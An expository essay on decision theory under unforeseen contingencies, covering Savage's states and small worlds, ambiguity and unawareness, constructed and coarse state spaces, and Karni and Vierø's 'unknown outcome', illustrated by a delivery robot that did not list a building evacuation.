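# Savage's state space and subjective states from menus as models of an AI system's unforeseen contingencies

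## States, acts, menus and unforeseen contingencies

Decision theory studies how agents, whether people, firms or machines, choose when they do not know everything that bears on the outcome. In the standard theory, an agent has a list of ways the world might be, assigns each a probability, and picks the action that does best on average. An unforeseen contingency is a possibility that would matter if it happened but is missing from the list because the agent does not have it in mind when choosing. Economists came to the subject largely through contracts. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, point out that contracts usually assign broad rights instead of prescribing an action for every eventuality, and that the drafters of constitutions leave them vague on purpose so that later readers can adapt them. An AI system working in an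 environment its designers have only partly described raises the same difficulty, and there may be nobody available to adapt its instructions.

### The standard vocabulary

Most of the terms come from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) defines a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", and an event as a set of states. A consequence is anything that may happen to the agent, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state.

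Savage's example is an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, of unknown quality, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. That makes two states (good egg, rotten egg), three acts and six consequences, the worst of which is no omelet and five good eggs destroyed. But suppose the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. Savage says the problem then has four states, because each of the two possibilities for the egg is combined with each of the two answers to the culinary question. A state is complete only if it determines the result of every available act. If it doesn't, it has to be split, which the cook can do only after noticing the gap.

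Suppose a delivery robot can ride the lift, climb the stairs or wait outside. Its designers listed two states, lift working and lift broken, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, but did not list an evacuation of the building. The entries below are utilities, numbers that measure how good each consequence is by the robot's objective.

| Act | Lift works (0.8) | Lift broken (0.2) | Evacuation (unlisted) |
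|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lift | 10 | 0 | −50 |
| Take the stairs | 6 | 6 | −20 |
| Wait outside | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The expected utility of an act $f$ is the sum over states of probability times utility, $\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))$. On the two listed states the lift scores $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$, the stairs 6 and waiting 2, so the robot takes the lift. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it had probabilities and utilities and maximized expected utility, so an observer can in principle recover them from its choices. An event is null in Savage's sense when changing what an act yields there never changes the agent's choices. The usual reading is that the agent gives the event probability zero.

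A menu is a nonempty set of options from which the agent will choose later. Keeping several options open can be valuable when the agent expects to learn something before it chooses. If the robot will find out at the door whether the lift works, the menu {lift, stairs} is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6 = 9.2$, more than either option alone. Economists call this a preference for flexibility. Adding "wait" leaves the menu's value at 9.2, because waiting is not the best option in either listed state. Waiting is the best option in an evacuation, but the list omits that state, so a robot that uses the list has no reason to give up anything to keep open the only option that would spare it a loss in an evacuation.

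### Four conditions

There is more than one way for the robot to be in the dark, and the differences matter for what follows.

Under risk, the agent has the list of states and their probabilities. The robot's 0.8 might come from years of maintenance records. Under ambiguity, the agent has the list but does not, or cannot, express its uncertainty as a single probability distribution. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, trace this idea to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty in 1921, and to Daniel Ellsberg, who showed in 1961 that many people prefer known probabilities to unknown ones in ways that violate Savage's axioms. They repeat a comparison of two coins, one tested extensively and found fair, the other completely unknown. A Savage agent with no reason to favour either side would call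 both coins fifty-fifty. Many people would still prefer to bet on the first, and one way to model them is to give the second coin a range of probabilities, say 45 to 55 percent, instead of a single one. If the robot's lift is new and the robot knows only that it works with probability between 0.5 and 0.9, then the lift is worth between 5 and 9, and a robot that judges each act by its worst case takes the stairs for a sure 6. Ambiguity changes the robot's choice here, but the robot still has no concept of an evacuation.

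Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, describes unawareness of a possibility as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. No amount of further data on the lift would make the robot aware of evacuations. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, use a broader notion, on which an agent is aware of a possibility if it could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, early industrialists, who could not have imagined a global greenhouse effect, were unaware of it, and so is someone who forgets about health when weighing up careers. Dekel and colleagues also allow that an unforeseen contingency need not be inconceivable, since a party to a contract could typically have thought of it given enough time. A machine that forgets a possibility needs a different repair from one that cannot represent it.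 A checklist might fix forgetfulness, but it does little for a system with no internal variable in which to record the item.

An agent with awareness of unawareness knows that its list of possibilities is incomplete but not what is missing. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, model decision makers who anticipate learning things they cannot yet imagine. Past surprises do not guarantee this awareness. In the model of *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent may have repeatedly discarded its beliefs after surprising observations and still never consider that its current beliefs are incomplete. An agent with this awareness cannot know exactly which possibilities it lacks, because it could then assign each a small probability and would be back to ordinary uncertainty. It can only guess how likely it is to encounter something inexplicable and how good or bad that would be.

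This last condition is hard to tell from ambiguity by behaviour alone, since both tend to produce caution. Dekel and colleagues complained in 1998 that nobody had yet found a thought experiment about unforeseen contingencies that a suitably modified version of Savage's theory clearly gets wrong, as Ellsberg had for unknown probabilities. They also wondered whether the distinction could be formalised. *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies* (Kochov, 2018) draws a formal distinction by looking at choices made over time instead of at a single moment.

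### Why zero probability is something else

If we look only at the moment of choice, we can reasonably model the robot as giving an evacuation probability zero. A robot that has never considered evacuations computes 8, 6 and 2 and takes the lift, as does one that has considered them and ruled them out. Dekel and colleagues discuss a model by Modica, Rustichini and Tallon in which the agent implicitly assumes a default, for instance that there will be no revolution. They note that in some settings this model is equivalent to expected utility with zero probability on the unforeseen states.

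The difference shows when somebody speaks. Dekel and colleagues propose a test: if an agent has not foreseen x, then merely hearing that x "might or might not happen" may lead it to choose differently, although the remark carries no information. Tell the robot that there might or might not be an evacuation. The sentence is a tautology and excludes nothing. A robot that had already given evacuations zero has learned nothing, and should carry on as before. A robot that lacked the possibility now has a new state on its list and needs a probability for it. Call that probability $p$, and keep the odds of a working lift to a broken one at four to one. The three acts are now worth:

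- lift: $8 - 58p$
- stairs: $6 - 26p$
- wait: $2 - 2p$

The lift is best only when $p$ is below 1/16. Between 1/16 and 1/6 the stairs are best, and above 1/6 the robot should wait outside. A sentence with no content can therefore change the robot's route. Such a change can show that the possibility was new to the robot, but a failure to react does not prove that the robot had already allowed for it. A robot that settles on $p = 0.05$ after hearing the sentence will also keep taking the lift.

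In practice, remarks are rarely uninformative, because people have reasons for bringing things up. Francetich and Schipper (2025) model this in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*. A buyer is unaware of some of the costs a contractor might face. The contractor can mention them before the buyer draws up the contracts on offer, and the buyer then draws conclusions about this contractor's costs from his choice to mention them. The robot might similarly reason that nobody talks about evacuations for no reason. But the zero-probability account still fails. If $P(E) = 0$, then $P(E \mid R) = 0$ for any remark $R$ that has positive probability, so an agent that updates in the ordinary way stays at zero whether or not the remark carries information. The remark could still change the choice in another way, for example by leading the robot to suspect that the lift is out of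 order, and a well-controlled test has to hold that fixed.

Dekel and colleagues have a second argument, which does not depend on what anyone says. One attraction of a short contract over a long one is that the near future is easier to foresee. Parties who merely gave distant contingencies probability zero would see no harm in leaving them out, so they would not see this advantage. Likewise, an operator deciding whether to fix the robot's routes for a week or a year has reason to prefer a week only if they suspect that the list of contingencies will become outdated.

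Schipper turns the distinction into a criterion for behaviour. An agent is unaware of an event when both the event and its negation are null. A robot that has ruled out evacuations treats "evacuation" as null but not "no evacuation", since it regards a prize payable if there is no evacuation as a sure gain. For the unaware robot, a prize tied to either one makes no difference. The criterion is hard to apply in practice because whoever offers such a bet has to mention evacuations, which may end the unawareness the bet was meant to detect. Schipper concedes this, comparing it to a buyer who becomes aware of new events by reading the fine print of a contract. His theory excludes such cases by assumption.

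### Designer, system and analyst

Dekel and colleagues observe that the states in the usual models are both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If the agent is unaware of something, its descriptions must be less complete than the analyst's, so a model that does not keep the two apart cannot capture unforeseen contingencies.

In their example, an agent thinks only about rain, but there may also be a revolution in Haiti. The agent can buy an umbrella, save the money or invest it in Haiti. The payoffs of the umbrella and the savings depend only on rain, so the agent's two-state table has a definite number for each. The investment pays 10 if there is no revolution and −100 if there is one, so it is unclear what belongs in the box marked "rain". All three of the robot's acts have the same problem as the investment. For example, the system assigns the lift a payoff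 of 10 under "lift works", but the analyst can see that this state includes both an ordinary day, with a payoff of 10, and an evacuation, with a payoff of −50.

With a deployed AI system, the designer is a third party whose list can differ from both of the others. The designer may know that buildings get evacuated but leave this out to keep the problem small. In that case the designer foresaw the evacuation and the system did not. Savage thought everyone has to simplify in a similar way. He called the simplified description a small world and admitted that he could give no general rule for choosing one. The reverse can also happen. Suppose the robot includes a language model that can discuss fire drills at length, but its route planner has only one variable, whether the lift works. By Steele and Stefánsson's criterion, this robot is still unaware of the evacuation when it picks a route, because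 it can't take the evacuation into account.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, formalize the gap between system and analyst. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward, and the agent keeps value functions, which estimate the future reward it can expect from each state. In their model the full set of states is $S$, but the value functions cover only a smaller "aware domain" $S_0$, and an action chosen on the basis of $S_0$ can take the agent outside it. Only the analyst represents the full set $S$. The model fixes the available actions from the start, which is a real restriction because, as Steele and Stefánsson note, an agent can also be unaware of its options. Perhaps the robot, for example, could have called a member of staff. The analyst can miss states too, and the robot's table has a third column only because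 somebody thought of evacuations.

To represent the robot's ignorance, a framework has to let the analyst keep the evacuation on one list and off the other. It also has to imply that, in some choice or sequence of choices, the robot behaves differently than it would if it gave the evacuation zero probability. The candidates are Savage's fixed list, a list with an added "unknown outcome", states inferred from choices among menus, and models with several state spaces or with none.

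Modelling the robot's ignorance may not help it act well. Ignorance can be harmless. Dekel and colleagues describe a commuter who considers almost none of the roadworks and ambulances that might affect the drive, but loses nothing as long as the estimates of travel time are good. A faithful model of ignorance can also leave behaviour unchanged. Suppose the robot suspects, with probability $q$, that something it has not thought of will happen, and values that at $v$ whichever act it takes. Each act's old score $x$ becomes $(1-q)x + qv$. If $q < 1$, the order of the three acts is unchanged, and the robot still takes the lift. To choose differently because of this suspicion, it would need some reason to think the unknown event would be worse inside the lift than outside the building, and it would then already know something about what it had missed. A crude rule such as "stay outside when people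 are streaming out" would have served the robot well that day without representing its ignorance at all.

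## The case for one fixed list of states

Savage's framework may be good enough even for a robot that has never heard of evacuations. Dekel and colleagues call a model of choice an "as if" model if it can get an agent's behaviour right without describing what the agent has in mind. They prove that standard state spaces cannot represent unawareness, but that theorem concerns what an agent knows. A defender of Savage can accept the theorem and ask only for a fixed list of states that, with suitable probabilities and utilities, leads to the right choices.

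### Savage's theorem and small worlds

Savage starts from an agent's preferences over acts, where $f \succsim g$ means that the agent likes $f$ at least as much as $g$. If the preferences satisfy his axioms, there are a probability measure $\mu$ on the states and a utility function $u$ on the consequences such that

$$f \succsim g \iff \sum_{\omega}\mu(\omega)\,u(f(\omega)) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega}\mu(\omega)\,u(g(\omega)).$$

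The sums assume a finite list of states. Savage's axioms require an infinite list, though other theorists have found axioms for finite ones. Most of the problems discussed below come from two of Savage's axioms. One, the sure-thing principle, is that if two acts have the same consequences on some event, the preference between them depends only on their consequences outside that event. The other is that the agent ranks consequences the same way whichever non-null event has occurred.

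A complete state only has to describe what affects the consequences of the available acts. Savage considered using one world, the whole history of the universe, for every problem. He gave up the idea because it was vague, and he suspected that nobody could make it precise without losing its universality. He also thought that small worlds made the mathematics simpler.

Savage forms a smaller world from a larger one "by neglecting some distinctions between states, not by ignoring some states outright". His example is a dozen eggs, one of them brown. "The brown egg is rotten" is a single state of the small world that contains only that egg, but in the world of the whole dozen it covers $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ states, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven. On this reading, the robot's list does not omit the evacuation, because "lift works" already covers every evacuation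 during which the lift works.

The payoffs must then account for those evacuations. Savage treats a consequence in the small world as an act in the larger one. In his example, Jones is deciding whether to spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or to keep the money. Each option is a gamble, even though it looks like a sure thing. The convertible is worth more if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and either car is a mistake if somebody in the family falls ill. The utility of each option is therefore an average. Suppose that an evacuation is under way on one in a hundred of the occasions when the lift works. The lift's entry under "lift works" should then be $0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-50) = 9.4$ instead of 10, and a robot with that number needs no concept of an evacuation.

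But someone has to supply the 9.4. A designer could compute it from the frequency of evacuations, or average the results of many trips without asking what went wrong on the bad ones. Savage also allowed a person to drop states that seem virtually impossible, which might justify leaving the entry at 10. A designer who has no long record of trips and has never thought of evacuations has neither averaged them into the entry nor judged them too unlikely to matter.

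Correct averages still do not guarantee a sound small world. Savage called a small world a microcosm if its probabilities and utilities agree with those of the larger world, and a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies the axioms but may fail to agree. Take two small-world consequences, $h$ and a worse one $g$. The probability that choices inside the small world reveal for an event $B$ is

$$Q(B) = P(B)\,\frac{E(h-g \mid B)}{E(h-g)},$$

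where $P$ is the probability in the larger world. Suppose, just for this calculation, that a delivery is worth 10 on an ordinary day and nothing in an evacuation, that evacuations never happen while the lift works, and that they account for half the occasions on which it is broken. A delivery is then worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 9$ on average. An observer who offered the robot deliveries conditional on the state of the lift would infer that the lift works with probability $0.8 \times 10/9 \approx 0.89$, although the true figure is 0.8. Nothing in the robot's choices would look inconsistent. Savage thought there was little danger of being taken in like this, but he admitted that he could find no test for it that did not involve taking the larger world "much too seriously".

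Savage wrote that the proverb "look before you leap", taken to its extreme, would have a person choose one policy for a whole lifetime, covering every contingency. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought that even a picnic or a game of chess was too much to plan this way. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, quotes the phrase as a verdict on using the theory outside a small world. That reading goes a little beyond Savage's sentence, but it fits what he says next, which is that people manage by confining their attention to a world small enough to look before they leap in.

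Binmore explains the restriction by describing what Savage expected an agent to do before the axioms apply. The agent considers every piece of information it might later receive, asks what it would then believe, and adjusts its hunches until all the answers fit together. This is impossible if the agent cannot even guess what later lists of states will contain. Binmore also points out that the axioms concern consistency, not accuracy, so the robot that computes 8, 6 and 2 is consistent even though it rides the lift into an evacuation. Engineers can sometimes make a world small, say by fencing off a warehouse aisle, but this would be hard to do in a public building with lifts and stairs.

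### States built from acts and consequences

The designers might do better to construct the states from acts and consequences instead of guessing at causes. Peter Fishburn suggested this in 1970, taking the acts and consequences as given, and David Schmeidler and Peter Wakker took the same approach in 1987. Karni's *States of nature and the nature of states* (2017) defends it at length. Let $A$ be the set of acts and $C$ the set of consequences. A state is a function that assigns a consequence in $C$ to each act in $A$, and the list of states contains all $|C|^{|A|}$ such functions. As long as $A$ and $C$ are complete, the list covers everything that can happen, because whatever happens, each act would have had some result.

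The robot's two listed columns contain four different payoffs (10, 6, 2 and 0). Assigning one of these to each of the three acts in every possible way gives $4^3 = 64$ states. If we write a state as the payoffs of the lift, the stairs and waiting, in that order, the designers' two states are (10, 6, 2) and (0, 6, 2). The other 62 include (0, 0, 2), in which both routes fail and waiting outside is best. This state may give the robot a reason to keep "wait" on its menu, which the original list did not, and nobody had to think of a new hazard to include it.

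The evacuation, (−50, −20, 0), is not among the 64 states because −50 and −20 are not among the four payoffs. Adding them expands the list to $6^3 = 216$ states, including the evacuation. The best argument for the construction is that designers who listed "robot wrecked" and "robot blocks a crowded stairwell" for any reason would have covered the evacuation's payoffs without thinking of evacuations. Outcomes are often easier to list than causes, and one can picture a wrecked robot without knowing what might wreck it.

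Karni argues that decision theory loses nothing by ignoring causes. If every act has the same result under two background conditions, they count as one state for the purpose of choosing. He also insists that observers be able to agree on what happened, since otherwise nobody could settle a bet on it. In his version of Savage's omelet example, breaking the egg into the bowl has two possible results, breaking it into the saucer has two, and throwing it away has one, because nobody then sees whether it was good. Combining these results gives four states. In two of them, the same egg would turn out good if broken into the bowl and bad if broken into the saucer, or the reverse. Savage's table omits these two states because he assumed that inspection is reliable. In Karni's version, the cook decides whether to rule them out.

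But ruling out states can also bring back the robot's original ignorance. Karni lets an agent discard any state in which an act has a result the agent considers infeasible. If the designers believe that the lift can yield only 10 or 0, the stairs only 6 and waiting only 2, the 64 states shrink to $2 \times 1 \times 1 = 2$. Karni also accepts that the sets of acts and consequences can be incomplete. The list of states is exhaustive only relative to those sets. A newly discovered consequence adds states, while a new act splits the old ones. With "call a member of staff" as a fourth act, the 64 states become 256.

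The construction is also hard to reconcile with Savage's theorem, which requires the agent to rank every function from states to consequences. With 64 states and four consequences there are $4^{64}$ such functions, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, although the robot has only three actions to choose from. If payoffs can be any real numbers, as Dekel and colleagues suppose, the agent must rank all functions from $\mathbb{R}^3$ to $\mathbb{R}$. They object that most of these acts are artificial and that nobody could observe a choice among them. For example, the robot would have to rank an act that yields 10 in exactly those states where the lift, the stairs and waiting all yield nothing, even though it has no way to perform that act.

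Artificial acts were a problem for Savage even without constructed states. Karni recounts a 1971 exchange of letters in which the game theorist Robert Aumann described to Savage a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man thinks her chances of survival are even, but he would rather bet $100 on her survival than on a coin, because the money would be worth little to him without her. If her death is a state, Savage's theory requires an act that leaves her alive and well in that state. Savage replied that he could contemplate the possibility that she "dies medically and yet is restored in good health to her husband". Karni's construction gives this a more plausible meaning: a new treatment that would save her in circumstances where the existing ones fail. The act is still imaginary, and Karni concedes that nobody could settle a bet on the operation if the imaginary treatment took its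 place.

Karni's general answer to the objection is that real bets can often reveal an agent's probabilities. In a race between two horses, the only basic act is running the race, the states are a win for either horse or a dead heat, and people can choose among bets that pay money in each state. The robot is a harder case because it can take only one route. If it takes the stairs and gets 6, that result shows that the true state is one of the 16 with a 6 in the middle, but not what the robot would have got by taking the lift. Settling a bet on the whole triple would require something like three identical robots sent off at once.

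The objection about artificial acts is weaker for a machine than for a person, because engineers may be able to write probabilities into a robot directly, whereas an economist has to infer a person's probabilities from choices. But if engineers do this, the theorem no longer supplies the probabilities. A robot with all 216 states still takes the lift if its engineers give (−50, −20, 0) a tiny probability, and the construction doesn't help them choose that probability.

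### Rain and revolution

Constructed lists grow quickly. Twenty acts and six payoffs give $6^{20}$ states, more than three quadrillion, so in practice designers will often return to a short list of coarse ones. *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity* (Epstein, Marinacci and Seo, 2007) studies agents who know that their contingencies are coarse, meaning that they leave out details affecting the outcome. A coarse contingency cannot be a state in Savage's sense, because it does not determine a single consequence for each act.

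The example of rain and a revolution in Haiti, from Dekel and colleagues, makes the difficulty exact. These are the payoffs as the analyst sees them:

| Act | Rain and revolution | Rain only | Revolution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy umbrella | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Save | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Invest in Haiti | −100 | 10 | −100 | 10 |

The agent considers only whether it rains, and it needs one number for the investment if it rains, $x$, and another if it does not, $x'$. Savage's method would treat each number as a gamble on whether there is a revolution. Dekel and colleagues set this method aside as ill suited to the problem, and an agent that has not considered revolutions could hardly work out what the gamble is worth.

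The simplest repair is to have the agent make a default assumption about what it doesn't foresee. In the model of Modica, Rustichini and Tallon, the agent implicitly assumes that there will be no revolution, so $x = x' = 10$. Investing in Haiti then beats both alternatives in either weather, so the agent invests however likely it thinks rain is. It needs to know nothing about revolutions, which suits a model of complete unawareness but gives the agent no protection against them. The model's equivalence to assigning the unforeseen states zero probability can fail, for example when bankruptcy penalties are large. Their *Unawareness and bankruptcy* studies a market of such agents and finds that it may have no equilibrium. Where it proves that one exists, the proof relies mainly on there being enough states that all the agents foresee.

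Ghirardato (1995), in *Coping With Ignorance*, models an agent who does know that its states are too coarse. An act now assigns each state a set of possible consequences, so the investment's entry is {−100, 10} whether or not it rains. The agent values a set $y$ by weighing its worst member against its best:

$$u(y) = \alpha(y)\min_{x \in y}u(x) + [1-\alpha(y)]\max_{x \in y}u(x).$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures pessimism. The investment is worth $10 - 110\alpha$. If the probability of rain is one half, the umbrella is worth 5.5 and saving is worth 4, so the agent invests only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.04.

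With the same $\alpha$ for every set, the robot values the lift at $8 - 58\alpha$, the stairs at $6 - 26\alpha$ and waiting at $2 - 2\alpha$. It would compute the same values if it had evacuations on its list with probability $\alpha$, but only because the evacuation in this example is the worst case for all three acts. Suppose somebody offers the investor in Haiti a second asset, which pays 10 if there is a revolution and −100 if there is not. Its set is also {−100, 10}, so the investor must value it the same as the first. At $\alpha = 0.8$ both are worth −78. The investor behaves as if a revolution had probability 0.8 when assessing the first asset and 0.2 when assessing the second, and no single probability fits both. Ghirardato's agent therefore has what decision theorists call non-additive beliefs, although it obeys a version of the sure-thing principle at the level of its coarse states.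 *Understanding the nonadditive probability decision model* (Mukerji 1996) also derives non-additive beliefs from an agent's awareness that its foresight is incomplete, and then adds a form of caution.

Ghirardato's agent does not know why the investment might return −100, but it must know that −100 is possible. Likewise, the robot's set for the lift includes −50 only if somebody has thought of that outcome, which is the same requirement that the constructed list imposed. Dekel and colleagues raise the related objection that the theory takes the sets as given. If an observer cannot recover the sets from the agent's preferences, it is unclear what choices would refute the theory. They acknowledge that Savage also assumed that the agent saw its acts as the modeller did.

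Skiadas (1997), in *Subjective Probability under Additive Aggregation of Conditional Preferences*, meets that complaint by leaving consequences out of the starting materials. Acts are bare labels, and the agent in effect ranks pairs: this act if this event occurs, against that act if that event occurs. When the rankings satisfy his axioms, act $f$ given event $E$ has the value

$$u(f,E) = \sum_{s \in E}\frac{\mu(s)}{\mu(E)}\,u(f,\{s\}).$$

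The term $u(f,\{s\})$ is the value of act $f$ in coarse state $s$, and it comes from the agent's preferences instead of the modeller's table. For "invest" under "rain" it might be 6.7, the value implied by a 3 percent chance of revolution. The agent must already have a sound overall estimate of how investments turn out when it rains, but it does not have to know about revolutions. A robot could learn such an estimate from experience if that experience included a few rare events such as evacuations.

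A single number also doesn't show how much the agent distrusts it. Dekel and colleagues return to the example of short and long contracts to make this point. An agent may be surer of its estimate for the near future, but two cells that both contain 6.7 would not show the difference. Ghirardato's set contains that sort of information, but it isn't derived from behaviour. Skiadas does derive his values from behaviour, but each is a single number instead of a set.

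### Acts the agent does not understand

Walker and Dietz (2018), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, keep the coarse states and assign probabilities to what might happen within them. Their example is an oil trader who can buy a million dollars' worth of futures at $100 a barrel. She can think of two relevant contingencies. If peace holds in the Middle East, the price in six months might be anything from $70 to $115, and if war breaks out, anything from $85 to $130. She can also bet on a horse that is sure to win if it has recovered from tendinitis and sure to lose if not. Her states determine the payoff of the horse bet but not of the futures, and in that sense she understands only the horse bet.

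Given a choice between $100 if the horse wins and $100 if the futures return more than $1.1 million, the trader bets on the horse winning. Given a choice between $100 if the horse loses and $100 if the futures return $1.1 million or less, she bets on the horse losing. A Savage agent with a strict preference in the first choice thinks a win for the horse is more likely than a high return. It must then think a loss is less likely than a low return, so it would choose the futures bet the second time. The trader violates the sure-thing principle, but Walker and Dietz think she may be justified because she chose the bet she understands both times.

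In their model, each coarse state $s$ has a probability $\pi(s)$. Within it the agent considers every possible assignment of payoffs to acts, much as in Fishburn's construction, with a probability distribution $\mu_s$ over these assignments. If $w(a)$ is the payoff of act $a$ under assignment $w$, the value of the act is

$$V(a) = \sum_{s}\pi(s)\,u\!\left(\int \varphi(w(a))\,d\mu_s\right).$$

The function $\varphi$ represents the agent's attitude to uncertainty that its states do not explain, and $u(\varphi(x))$ represents its attitude to ordinary risk. Suppose $\varphi(x) = \sqrt{x}$ and $u(t) = t^2$, so that the agent is neutral about ordinary risk, and every chance is one half. The horse bet is worth $0.5 \times 100 = 50$. The futures bet has an average $\varphi$ of $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ in each state, so it is worth $5^2 = 25$. The two reversed bets are also worth 50 and 25, so the agent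 chooses the horse both times. Walker and Dietz call this pattern ignorance aversion and prove that an agent has it exactly when $u$ is convex.

Walker and Dietz argue against using the oil price as the trader's list of states, because "the price is $110" only restates that the futures return $1.1 million, and the trader cannot be sure that every price is possible in a consistent state of affairs. The same applies to the robot's triples, which give the payoffs without explaining how they could come about.

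Probabilities inside the coarse states give this model an advantage over those of Mukerji and Ghirardato. Walker and Dietz imagine a policy-maker deciding whether to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 90 percent or by 30 percent, who thinks that either policy could have almost any payoff whether or not temperature is sensitive to emissions. If she had only sets of possible payoffs, she would have to rate the two policies equally and be indifferent to how sensitive the climate is. Probabilities allow her to regard high sensitivity as bad news and to prefer the deeper cut if sensitivity is high.

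In exchange, the agent needs a probability for every assignment of payoffs in every state. It must also know the range within which all payoffs fall, and its coarse states must cover everything that could happen. The range is easier to supply than Ghirardato's sets, since designers can put bounds on a robot's score without listing what might produce each value. An outcome they cannot score would need a placeholder. Walker and Dietz think covering everything is also a mild requirement, because one can always add the contingency "none of the above occurs". The robot's designers could add that column, but they would then have to say how likely the lift is to yield −50 in it, with no idea what it contains.

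## The case for adding an unknown outcome to the list

Machina (2003), in *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory*, reaches the same catch-all column by varying Savage's omelet example. If the sixth egg turns out to be hollow, neither of Savage's two states has occurred, because breaking it into the bowl gives neither a six-egg omelet nor five ruined eggs. An agent with reason to expect surprises can add a final state for everything else, but Machina concedes that this state has "a very ill-defined consequence".

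A list of states built from acts and consequences would include the hollow egg, because it leaves the cook with a five-egg omelet, which is already among Savage's consequences. That construction fails only when the outcome is new, as the evacuation's −50 and −20 were for the robot. Karni and Vierø deal with new outcomes by putting "none of the above" among the consequences instead of among the states.

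Karni and Vierø start with a finite set $A$ of basic actions and a finite set $C$ of known consequences, and add an abstract consequence $x$, which means "none of the consequences in $C$". It may stand for one undiscovered consequence, many, or none. A state assigns to each action either a known consequence or $x$, so there are $(|C|+1)^{|A|}$ states. In $|C|^{|A|}$ of them, every action has a known consequence, and Karni and Vierø call these states fully describable. The rest assign $x$ to at least one action.

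The robot has three acts and four listed payoffs (10, 6, 2 and 0). Adding $x$ increases the number of constructed states from 64 to $5^3 = 125$. The evacuation now falls under $(x, x, 0)$, the state in which something unlisted happens to the robot in the lift and on the stairs but waiting outside yields 0. The designers don't have to think of evacuations to include this state, or even of a wrecked robot or a blocked stairwell, as they did when the list contained only known payoffs.

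### Two medications and nine states

Karni and Vierø's example is a choice between two medications for the same condition, one in use for some time and the other newly approved. The new one did better in tests, but it may have long-term side effects that nobody can yet describe. Each medication can succeed or fail, and $x$ stands for an unknown side effect.

| | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ | $s_5$ | $s_6$ | $s_7$ | $s_8$ | $s_9$ |
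|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | success | failure | success | failure | $x$ | $x$ | success | failure | $x$ |
| New | success | success | failure | failure | success | failure | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |

The first four states are fully describable. A patient who trusts the old medication's record treats $s_5$, $s_6$ and $s_9$ as null, since the old medication has an unknown effect in those states, but can still give $s_7$ and $s_8$ positive probability. A single catch-all column would not separate these cases, because it would record that something unforeseen had happened but not which medication had caused it.

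As in Savage's theory, the agent must also rank acts that nobody can perform directly, such as bets on the states. Karni and Vierø require that every bet can be settled once the uncertainty is over, which limits the states in which a bet may yield $x$. Suppose somebody promises to give the patient "whatever new consequence turns up". In $s_7$ a new consequence turns up, so by the time the promise falls due, it is clear what was promised. In $s_1$ both medications work, so there is no new consequence to give. An act may therefore yield $x$ in $s_5$ to $s_9$ but not in $s_1$ to $s_4$. Of the $3^9 = 19{,}683$ functions from the nine states to the three consequences, $2^4 \times 3^5 = 3{,}888$ meet this condition. They include the two medications but not an act that yields $x$ in every state.

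This restriction is also why Karni and Vierø do not simply add $x$ to Savage's list of consequences. Savage's theory would require the agent to rank the act that yields $x$ for certain, but "none of the above" does not describe anything the agent could be certain of getting. And if the list of states were fixed beforehand, the agent could assign a utility to $x$ but could not assign a probability to a discovery, because no event would represent one.

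The bets are still as hard to settle as they were for the robot's triples, because someone has to know what both medications would have done to the same patient.

### The utility of the unknown

Karni and Vierø let the agent choose at random among acts, and they impose the usual axioms of expected utility on preferences over these lotteries, along with a few that deal with $x$. One of the additional axioms, separability, keeps the agent's attitude to $x$ from depending on what an act pays in the fully describable states. They prove that the agent then has a unique probability measure $\pi$ on the states and values an act $f$ at

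$$V(f) = \sum_{s \in C^A} \pi(s)\,u(f(s)) \; + \sum_{s \in \hat{C}^A \setminus C^A} \pi(s)\,u^*(f(s)),$$

where $\hat{C}$ is $C$ with $x$ added. The function $u^*$ agrees with $u$ on known consequences and adds one number, $u^*(x)$, the utility of the unknown. For a basic action the formula reduces to the ordinary expected utility of its known consequences plus the probability that it yields $x$ times $u^*(x)$. If the agent treats every state containing $x$ as null, it is a standard expected utility maximizer.

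To apply this to the robot, simplify its payoffs so that a delivery is worth 10 by either route and a failed delivery 0. Suppose that the designers' estimates are these:

| Act | Delivered | Failed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lift | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Take the stairs | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

The lift corresponds to the new medication and the stairs to the old one. The lift is worth $8 + 0.02\,u^*(x)$ and the stairs are worth 7.5, so the robot switches to the stairs when $u^*(x)$, the value of the unknown outcome, is below −25. At −50, the true value of riding the lift during an evacuation, the lift is worth 7 and the robot takes the stairs. A robot that had never considered unlisted outcomes would have no term for them in its calculation.

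The number −25 means that, if something new is discovered, the robot will be indifferent between accepting a failed delivery and taking a gamble with a 5/7 chance of a successful delivery and a 2/7 chance of the new outcome, whatever it is, since $\tfrac{5}{7}\times 10 = \tfrac{2}{7}\times 25$. Karni and Vierø interpret the number as fear or excitement. An agent with a higher number is more optimistic about discoveries. In a machine, the number would more likely be a setting. Their theorem shows that consistent preferences imply some such number, but it doesn't determine which one, so the designers must choose it.

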